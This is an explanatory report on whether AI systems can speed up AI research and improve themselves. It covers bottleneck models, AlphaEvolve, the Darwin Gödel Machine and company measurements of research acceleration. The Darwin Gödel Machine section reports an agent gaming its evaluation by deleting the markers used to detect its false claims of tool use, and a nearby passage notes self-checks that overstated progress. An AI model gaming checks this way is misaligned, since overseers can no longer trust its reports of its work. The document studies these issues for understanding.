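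In the same year, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they had different designs and developers. If this continues, the effective number of minds could fall as models improve.

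Despite these results, repeated attempts by one model can still be useful. The small Qwen model solved about six times as many competition problems within 256 attempts as in one, using the same weights throughout. Writing a metaphor also allows a model to use the most familiar idea, while a hard problem may require it to try another once that idea fails.

Human minds are not independent either. People with the same education and the same journals often have the same idea at nearly the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes research that predicts such twin discoveries from how close the scientists' work is. The effective number of scientists is therefore also smaller than the headcount. A fair comparison would require measuring human and machine variety on the same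 research problems, which nobody has done.

Having many copies of a model is more valuable when there are many separate problems, because each copy can work on a different one. Even if the copies all think alike, the number of problems solved can grow in proportion to the number of copies. OpenAI's attempt on thousands of open mathematical problems benefited from this scale. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends continue for another decade, effective computing power would increase ten billion times. In principle, for every copy of a model running today, developers could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. This would not make any one copy more intelligent, but Genewein and colleagues think it might be enough to run organisations that are collectively far more capable.

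### Teams and specialists

Genewein and colleagues point out that today's agent teams gain mostly from parallel work. This is probably because they lack the main human reason to specialise, which is to avoid years of extra training. A surgeon has no time to also qualify as a patent lawyer, but every copy of a model has already had the same training, so prompting one copy to act as a chemist does not add to its knowledge of chemistry.

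Agents could specialise more deeply if developers trained them on different material or let them gain different experience. For instance, an agent that has worked on one part of a large program for weeks might keep notes that would not fit into another agent's context window. Yingxuan Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that two agents with different models, prompts or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones. Henrich's equation would predict roughly this result if the differences increase β.

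Whether a team helps also depends on the task. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which agents can divide into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. Teams whose agents worked without checking one another let through far more errors than teams with a coordinator.

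Research includes tasks that can be done in parallel and tasks that must be done in order. A team can test 100 drug candidates at once, but it must run experiments one at a time when each depends on the result of the last. Adding agents would speed up the drug tests much more than the series of experiments.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. His opponents had a day to vote on each move. Four young players recommended moves, and anyone could post analysis on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

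The World played far better than its average member could have. Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, found a new move in the opening that gave Kasparov serious trouble, and she organised the analysis with strong players on the forum. Near the end of the game, though, her recommendation arrived too late because of an email problem, and the voters chose a weaker move that left the World with little hope. Kasparov also read the forum during the game, so his opponents' shared analysis helped him too.

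The thinking of 50,000 people with a day for each move didn't simply add up, or they would have easily beaten any individual. Most of them added little because they saw the same obvious moves and missed the same difficult ones. Voting could count their opinions but couldn't combine one person's insight about a pawn with another's about the king unless somebody understood both. The strongest analysis came from the few people who worked closely together.

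Machines can exchange messages much faster than people, which would have solved the problem of the late email. A model can also read thousands of pages of other models' analysis before it chooses a move. But if the models share blind spots, faster communication will make them agree sooner without correcting their mistakes, and the virus experiment suggests that constant contact could remove what variety they have.

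Two years before Kasparov beat the World team, IBM's Deep Blue beat him in a six-game match by spreading its search over 480 specialised chips. Each chip scored chess positions with the same formula, so the machine could compare their results directly and keep the best line of play. AI systems could pool their thinking similarly wherever they have a trustworthy common score, but faster communication won't provide one for open-ended research.

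## Which biological limits machines escape, and which limits replace them

Human bodies limit the growth of knowledge in several ways. People communicate slowly, sleep for a third of their lives, spend about two decades learning what others already knew, and eventually die. Chollet uses the pace of civilisation to estimate the pace of self-improving machines, but this inference holds only for causes of slowness that machines share. The table gives approximate values for the main limits.

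| Limit | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling speed | Neurons fire up to about 100 times a second | Chips run about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Power | 20 watts per brain | 1,000 watts or so per chip, and many chips per model |
| Size | 86 billion neurons, inside a skull | As many chips as a developer can buy, power and connect |
| Communication | 39 bits a second in speech | 100 billion bits a second over one fast network link |
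| Training | 20 years for every person | Months for a model, then minutes for each copy |
| Working life | 40 years | No fixed limit for stored weights |
| Text needed to learn | Under 100 million words by age 13 | Trillions of words |
| Physical experiments | Minutes to decades | The same |

### Speed, energy and size

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) explains that the firing rate of neurons limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence. If a person recognises a face within a second, the brain has taken at most about 100 sequential steps, even though billions of neurons work at the same time. Computers can carry out much longer sequences. If people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor from 2013 performed about 100 times as many steps in a day.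 This difference in speed matters most for research in which each step depends on the last.

The 20-million-fold difference between a chip's cycle rate and a neuron's firing rate greatly overstates how much faster a language model thinks than a person. A large model needs billions of tiny steps on a chip for every token. Commercial services often run large models at around 100 tokens a second, while a person speaks about three tokens a second. By that measure, the models are about 30 times faster. Developers can increase the speed with better chips or smaller models.

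The brain's energy supply leaves it little room to speed up. The brain weighs about 2 per cent of the body but uses about 20 per cent of a resting person's energy. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that each firing of a neuron uses so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in the cortex can be highly active at once. A bigger brain would need more food and a bigger skull, which would make birth more dangerous.

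Machines escape the limit on size, but doing so takes a lot of energy. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Genewein and colleagues list energy efficiency as a possible advantage of biology, because analogue computation could in principle be more efficient than digital.

### Speech and copying

In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured the information rate of speech in 17 languages. Speakers of some languages produce syllables much faster than speakers of others, but each syllable carries less information, and the average rate was about 39 bits a second.

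A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, can be copied over a fast network link in 80 seconds. Sending the same 8 trillion bits at the rate of speech would take about 6,500 years. People also can't read out the connections in their brains, so a student has to rebuild a teacher's skill from words, demonstrations and practice.

Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of a model can also pool what they learn by averaging the weight changes computed from each copy's experience. If 10,000 copies each worked on a different problem for a day, developers could in principle combine the lessons into one model that evening. This works only among models with the same design. A record of another agent's actions may also be a poor guide to decisions, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

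Slow speech may also have helped people by forcing them to form compact abstractions. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence, who argues that people needed these because they could communicate so little of what they thought. Machines with fast connections may not need such abstractions and may never learn to form them. Kirby's experiments fit this idea, because the "alien" language became orderly only because people had to remember it and pass it on. However, language models already learn many human abstractions from text, and it is unclear whether that is enough.

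### Education, death and the burden of knowledge

Chollet argues that as science expands, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. The economist Benjamin Jones named this "the burden of knowledge" in a 2009 paper. Newton's successors had to learn his physics before they could add to it, and the next generation had to learn their additions too. Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for new work, or by specialising, which makes them rely on teams.

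Jones found signs of both in US patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 years a decade. Teams grew by about 17 per cent a decade, and inventors became about 6 per cent less likely to switch fields between patents. In a later study, he found that Nobel laureates and other great inventors began producing major ideas when they were about eight years older at the end of the century than at the beginning, and did not make up for it by being more productive later in life. If someone starts at 31 instead of 23 and stops at 65, their career is 34 years long instead of 42, or 19 per cent shorter.

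MIRI replies that this burden exists because every new human has to start from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge". Copies of a finished model do avoid this, but new models often don't. When developers change a network's architecture, the old weights usually no longer fit, so they often start again from random weights and repeat the whole training. They do this only once per model, though, whereas a society has to educate every doctor and engineer individually.

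Models also seem to escape the narrow specialisation of human researchers. The results that OpenAI released in October 2026 span far more of mathematics than any living mathematician works in.

When people die, whatever they knew but never passed on is lost, whereas a stored model loses only the working notes that nobody saved. Death may also have helped science. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues reported that after eminent life scientists died early, outsiders published more in the dead scientists' fields, and those papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Cook and colleagues also found that fresh starts helped the networks they trained, so developers who keep one model indefinitely may miss this benefit.

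### The need for data

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 language model, Llama 3, on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as much. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the child also sees and handles things and has a brain shaped by evolution, while the model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages from the same text. The gap is also smaller for grammar alone. In BabyLM, a 2023 competition to train models on at most 100 million words, the winning design did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions.

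A professional who plays ten games of Go a day for 30 years plays about 110,000, roughly 2 per cent of the number AlphaGo Zero played in three days. The extra games cost DeepMind little because a computer can generate them almost without limit. The trained model can also be copied, so one training run serves every later use.

Needing a lot of data is a much bigger problem when each item takes time to collect. Suppose a chemist can learn to control a reaction from 20 experiments, a model needs 2,000, and the laboratory can run one a day. The chemist finishes in under three weeks and the model in five and a half years, however fast it computes. But a trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its context window, so the real gap may be far smaller than the gap in pretraining, and it probably varies by field.

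Ordinary text is also running short. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) predict that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that surpass them. Verified self-training has filled the gap in mathematics and coding, but Chan and colleagues expect that fields such as biology may have to rely more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

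### Chips, power and training runs

The number of machine researchers depends on the supply of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times larger or smaller. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. An AI company also has to divide its chips between thinking and experiments, a choice that human scientists never faced with their own brains.

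This supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The record for capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Growth at this rate may be hard to sustain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade the computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment about 2.5-fold, so most of the growth came from spending. The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the operational supply at the end of 2025. Once a few companies use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as factories make more chips. Anthropic lists chip production,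 the electricity grid and the connections between chips among the things that could replace intelligence as the limit on progress.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If the research between training runs takes another three months, doing that research instantly would only halve the interval between models. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could get around this by improving the same model with further training or by making training more efficient, but they don't know how far either can go.

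### How waiting limits faster thinkers

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which the researchers spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If they think 1,000 times faster, the 80 days shrink to about two hours, but the 20 days remain, so the project finishes only about five times sooner. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the time and thinking becomes s times faster,

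overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

With w = 0.2, the overall speedup can never exceed 5, however large s becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into a version of it, because human review of Claude's code has become a bottleneck.

Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but have to use existing computers, and guessed that progress would speed up by a factor of about 50. By Amdahl's law, that would mean waiting took up only about 1.9 per cent of the original time, or less than two days of the 100-day project.

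However, the formula assumes that faster researchers would run the same experiments as before. Yudkowsky expects them to choose smaller ones that finish sooner. A different formula allows for this kind of substitution:

overall speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, takes these weights from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. With these weights, researchers who think 1,000 times faster would speed up progress about 45-fold if computing power stayed the same, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess. The two formulas give such different answers because the first treats experiments as irreplaceable, while the second assumes that enough thought can always make up for a shortage of them.

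Kwa applied the second formula to Anthropic, whose staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before. If coding once took half their time and AI helped with nothing else, each researcher would get about 2.8 times as much done, but the company's research as a whole would speed up by only 1.77 times. Kwa warns that the true gain could be lower, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose, or code that hardly matters.

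The weights are guesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the rate of overall progress. By the post's interpretation, Anthropic's own estimate is closer to 40 times. Nobody has tested whether either relationship holds for researchers 1,000 times as fast, but if both did, progress would speed up about 20-fold under the first estimate and less than fourfold under the second.

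### Fields that wait and fields that don't

Yudkowsky suggests checking whether a field's laboratories close at night to tell whether the field is limited by thinking or by equipment. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so doubling the speed at which astronomers think would only make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Most other laboratories stand empty while their researchers sleep, so he argues that thinking must be the scarcer resource in those fields.

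Faster thinkers can run only a limited number of extra experiments by using idle equipment. If a laboratory is open for eight hours a day, running it around the clock allows at most three times as many experiments. After that, they have to design better experiments or build more laboratories.

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so the slow pace of human mathematicians was never a good reason to expect machines to be slow at it. The mathematical results of late 2026 support this. Medicine is close to the other extreme. Anthropic observes that greater intelligence doesn't remove the need to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use.

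Yudkowsky replies that instruments are slow partly because brains are slow. Once thought is fast and plentiful, investment will move to whatever is holding progress back. He also grants that new instruments take longer to build than new software, so progress could still be slow for a while. He considers whether a superintelligence might avoid this delay by predicting how proteins fold by thought alone and then soon building molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved much of the prediction problem in 2020, but no such machines had followed by late 2026. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, but it does show that laboratory work can still limit progress after much of the prediction problem is solved.

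### How much AI research waits for computing power

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine because its experiments run on computers but can be large and slow. In *Resource Democratization*, a 2024 survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about shortages of talent and data than of computing power. But people working at human speed may not notice a limit that would stop much faster researchers.

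Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person, for a 900-fold increase in mental labour. The main conclusion was that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. Spending also shows how much the companies rely on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about 10 per cent of it on the final training runs of released models.

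Whether thought can replace some of those experiments is harder to establish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how four AI companies divided their money between staff and computing power as prices changed from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if companies can easily replace one input with the other and 0 if they need the two in fixed proportions. Their first model, which counts total computing power, gave 2.58. Their second counts only experiments close to the size of the leading AI models, which become more expensive as those models grow, and gave an estimate indistinguishable from zero. Faster thinkers could get round a shortage of chips if the first estimate is right, but would achieve almost nothing without more chips if the second is.

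The data are not enough to choose between the models. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from a report about one company in one year, that research always used a third as much computing as training. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year suggests that research used far more than training, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

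Past discoveries partly support the view that small experiments are enough. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek had used in their models. About half could each have been developed with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. But among those that used significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that thought can replace computing power more easily in AI research than in most of the economy, and that there is a good chance a shortage would not slow progress until late in an intelligence explosion.

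Recent company reports are consistent with either view. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes computing power as "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Coding agents spread during that time, but OpenAI's computing power also grew significantly, so this figure doesn't show which was responsible for the rise.

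A company could find out how much computing power limits its progress by giving some teams faster agents and the same number of chips, and others more chips and the same agents. Failing that, it could publish how long its researchers and agents spend waiting for results. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much computing power, experiments and training runs slow their progress, because hardly anyone outside the companies can measure this.

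## What changes when the learner itself can be improved

Faster thinking and more computing power speed up a learner without changing how it learns. AI developers can also change the learner itself, by altering a network's architecture or training method. Human societies never had this option, which is the largest difference between their history and that of machines.

### Fixed brains and editable models

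Throughout recorded history, people greatly improved their books, instruments and institutions while the brains of newborn children stayed nearly the same. Genes changed a little. The ability to digest milk in adulthood, for example, spread through parts of Europe within several thousand years, which is fast for a genetic change. Schooling also affects how well people think. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds one to five IQ points. But the pupils' children don't inherit those points, so each generation needs schooling to gain them again.

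Neural networks have changed much more as learners than people have. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade. At that rate, it falls 59,000-fold in ten years, before counting any improvement in chips. Most of the reduction came from many small changes, and much less from breakthroughs. A child in ancient Rome, by comparison, took about as long to learn to speak as a child does now.

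These changes show that ordinary research can improve a learner a great deal. Human researchers made most of them, so they aren't examples of machines improving themselves.

Human brains hardly changed over the history of science, so that history is a better guide to AI systems that train themselves with a fixed design than to those that redesign the learner. Redesign may still be slow, because testing a new kind of learner means training one, and a change that helps a small network may not help a large one.

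### When brains did change

Brains did change before recorded history. *Australopithecus*, a relative of ours that lived about three million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres, and modern humans have one of about 1,350. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used this growth to ask whether each further gain in intelligence is much harder to achieve than the last.

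Yudkowsky starts from the energy brains use, which is so high that natural selection should enlarge them only if the extra ability is worth the extra food. Brains kept growing for a long time, which suggests that additional ability continued to be worth it. He thinks most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans lies in how the brain works, and less of it in size. Improving how a brain works would also make a bigger one more worth having.

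Yudkowsky concludes that the returns on larger brains and longer selection did not fall steeply on the way to human intelligence. If each step up in intelligence had required ten times as much brain as the step before, or ten times as many years of selection, our ancestors could not have got from *Australopithecus* to modern humans with only three times as much brain in a few million years. He also expects an AI that designs AI systems to progress faster than evolution did, because it could become a better designer each time, whereas natural selection did not become more intelligent.

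The evidence is thin because it comes from a single lineage, and nobody would be asking the question if that lineage hadn't succeeded. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analysed this kind of selection effect in 2012. Natural selection for intelligence may also have become stronger if clever rivals made intelligence more necessary, so steady growth in ability could hide falling returns. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, but nothing like our later technology.

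The timing also counts against explaining human success by brains alone. Skulls had roughly reached their modern size by 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so human power grew fastest long after brains had stopped getting bigger.

### Pope and Kulveit on culture

The AI researcher Quintin Pope offered an explanation in his 2023 essay "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn". The "sharp left turn" is Nate Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the training that made it behave well stops working. People who expect this often cite human evolution as a precedent.

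Pope describes evolution as a slow learning process with a fast one inside it. Natural selection changes genes slightly each generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. In a 25-year generation, a brain has almost 800 million seconds to learn. But when an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, and its genes retain almost none of it. Pope attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to culture, which prevented most of this loss. What people learned could now accumulate, so abilities grew at the speed of learning instead of the speed of selection.

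AI training already has this advantage. A network accumulates what it learns over a huge number of small weight changes, and it learns from text in which people recorded much of their knowledge. We therefore can't expect machines to make the same one-off gain. Pope accepts that progress could still be fast, for instance if AI systems do AI research or seek out useful training data for themselves, but he argues that human evolution is no evidence for this.

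This fits pretraining better than what happens afterwards. Whatever a model works out while people are using it is still lost unless someone saves it, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. A good method of continual learning might therefore produce a smaller version of the gain that Pope says AI has already had.

In "We don't understand what happened with culture enough" (2023), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that Pope misdescribes cultural evolution, because many animals also pass on what they learn. Young songbirds learn songs from older birds, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. Such traditions existed for a very long time without any take-off, so the start of cultural transmission can't by itself explain the human one. Kulveit thinks culture and brains drove each other's development. If nobody understands what carried humans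 past the threshold, it is too early to say that AI has already passed it.

Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues modelled a loop of this kind in 2018. In their model, larger brains can hold more knowledge, and large brains are more useful in a group with more knowledge. The loop produced runaway growth only under a narrow range of conditions, which included accurate learning from others.

Kulveit's objection is strong against the claim that cultural transmission alone caused the take-off, but weaker against a modified claim that humans were the first to transmit knowledge accurately enough for it to build up. Under either claim, Pope still has a point about machines, because developers can copy weights exactly.

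The loop between brains and culture is probably the closest human counterpart to AI that designs better AI, because knowledge changed the kind of learner that came next. The loop ran at the speed of genetic change, over three million years, or about 120,000 generations of 25 years, while a company can train a network with a new design in months. Fossils don't show how much a given improvement in culture improved brains, or how much those brains then improved culture, so the loop is little help in predicting how strong the same feedback would be in machines.

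### Better products, faster research and better improvers

It is hard to tell from news of better models whether AI systems have begun a self-improvement loop of their own, because "improvement" can mean several things. A company improves its product if a new model writes better code than the old one. It improves its research process if it finds such improvements faster. Recursive self-improvement requires AI systems to get better at making improvements, meaning that a newer system finds better ones than an older system would have found from the same starting point with the same resources.

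*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) recommends a "swap test" to check whether a new improver is better than an old one. Suppose the old improver raises a system's score from 50 to 60, and the new one then raises it from 60 to 75. The new improver may be better, or the second stretch may have been easier. In a swap test, both improvers start from the same 50-point system with the same budget, and researchers test the resulting systems on fresh tasks. To show that the gains compound, they would have to repeat the test with later improvers and find that the differences grow.

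Fresh tasks matter because even a useless loop can appear to make progress. Suppose an AI proposes 20 changes that have no real effect, and chance typically moves a test score by two points. The best of the 20 will seem to improve the score by almost four points. A loop that keeps the highest scorer every time will show steady gains.

Chen and colleagues also audited how often researchers do such tests. They read 114 studies in full, all available by October 2026, and 90 of these described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes, and only 22 per cent tested two or more reruns of the whole loop. When a person independently coded a random sample, the figures were lower, at 45 and 14 per cent. Twenty-six studies claimed to have produced a better improver. Of these, 23 reported some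 related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points with equal budgets.

In some loops, the system's own checks overstated its progress. In one self-play study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but the share of correct answers did not change. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

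A system may have improved its improver even if nobody tested for it. The audit covers published research, so it doesn't show what happens inside AI companies. But it is a good reason to be careful when a paper's title claims recursive self-improvement.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve computer programs. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores promising versions in a database and includes some of them in later prompts so that the models can build on them.

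AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

One of the programs AlphaEvolve improved was part of the software used to train Gemini, the model behind AlphaEvolve. The new version ran 23 per cent faster but cut Gemini's training time by only about 1 per cent, because that part had taken up only about 5 per cent of the total. Ten savings of that size, one after another, would reduce training time by less than 10 per cent. By comparison, researchers have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by about two-thirds every year.

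AlphaEvolve clearly improved some products and made Google's research slightly cheaper. Its developers called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop for improving the next version took months. Nobody showed that these gains made a Gemini model better at producing further improvements.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to improving its own improver. Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI published it in 2025. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

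The system started with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that let the model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive, showed it a record of tasks it had failed and had it rewrite its own program. The new agent then attempted a set of coding tasks. Any new agent that still worked joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor agent sometimes has good descendants.

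After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. On another set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. Useful changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and making several attempts and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. This version improved less, which suggests that the later agents had become better at making changes as well as at coding. Chen and colleagues don't accept this kind of comparison alone as proof that an agent has become better at making changes, because the two runs are soon changing different agents.

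The agents changed the software around the language model but not the model's weights, so the learner in the narrow sense stayed the same. They could also cheat. When Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

### Measurements at Anthropic

The leading companies work on a larger scale than research systems do. In June 2026, Anthropic published internal measurements. In one test, which it repeats for every model it releases, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

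This resembles a swap test, because different models start from the same program and pursue the same goal. It is good evidence that newer models are much better at making improvements on one kind of task. It doesn't measure how much earlier Claude models contributed to the advance, since Anthropic's staff also worked on Mythos Preview and had more computing power for it.

In a second experiment, AI agents worked on the open problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, with about $18,000 of computing. If the gap ran from 60 to 80 points, these results would be 64.6 and 79.4. The agents designed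 every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. So the models have some research judgement, but they look much better when compared with people's mistakes. A Claude judge might also favour Claude's way of thinking.

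In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial still shows that self-reports can be unreliable. Similar trials have become harder to run because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

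Counts of code don't depend on anyone's memory, but they measure only quantity. AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent a year later and 75 per cent by 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Epoch AI tried to measure the amount of work instead, by having three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's coding program Codex. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work in a day on a small but growing share of days. But writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to a better model.

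### Whether AI progress has sped up

A company's overall rate of progress is a better guide because it includes any bottlenecks. Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in October 2026, and its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

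An outside assessment of Anthropic reached a different result a few weeks later. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

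The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If so, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found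 most informative.

A sudden jump can also look like faster progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redrew the chart and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data well. One unusually large model could cause a jump. If AI is speeding up research, the faster rate should continue after the jump, but so far there are few models to check this against.

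Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, goes further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic itself had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate is so close to two, and so uncertain, that both views are consistent with the data.

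OpenAI's figures point to a larger change, but in a narrower measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by the company's chief scientist in November 2026, reports how well 13 of its models, after pretraining, predicted a fixed sample of the company's code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the average prediction penalty had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

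Another LessWrong user offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it solved those problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use computing power it already had. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability do not show the same break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this penalty does not reflect what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning.

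At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the October report when he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not say the process runs on its own.

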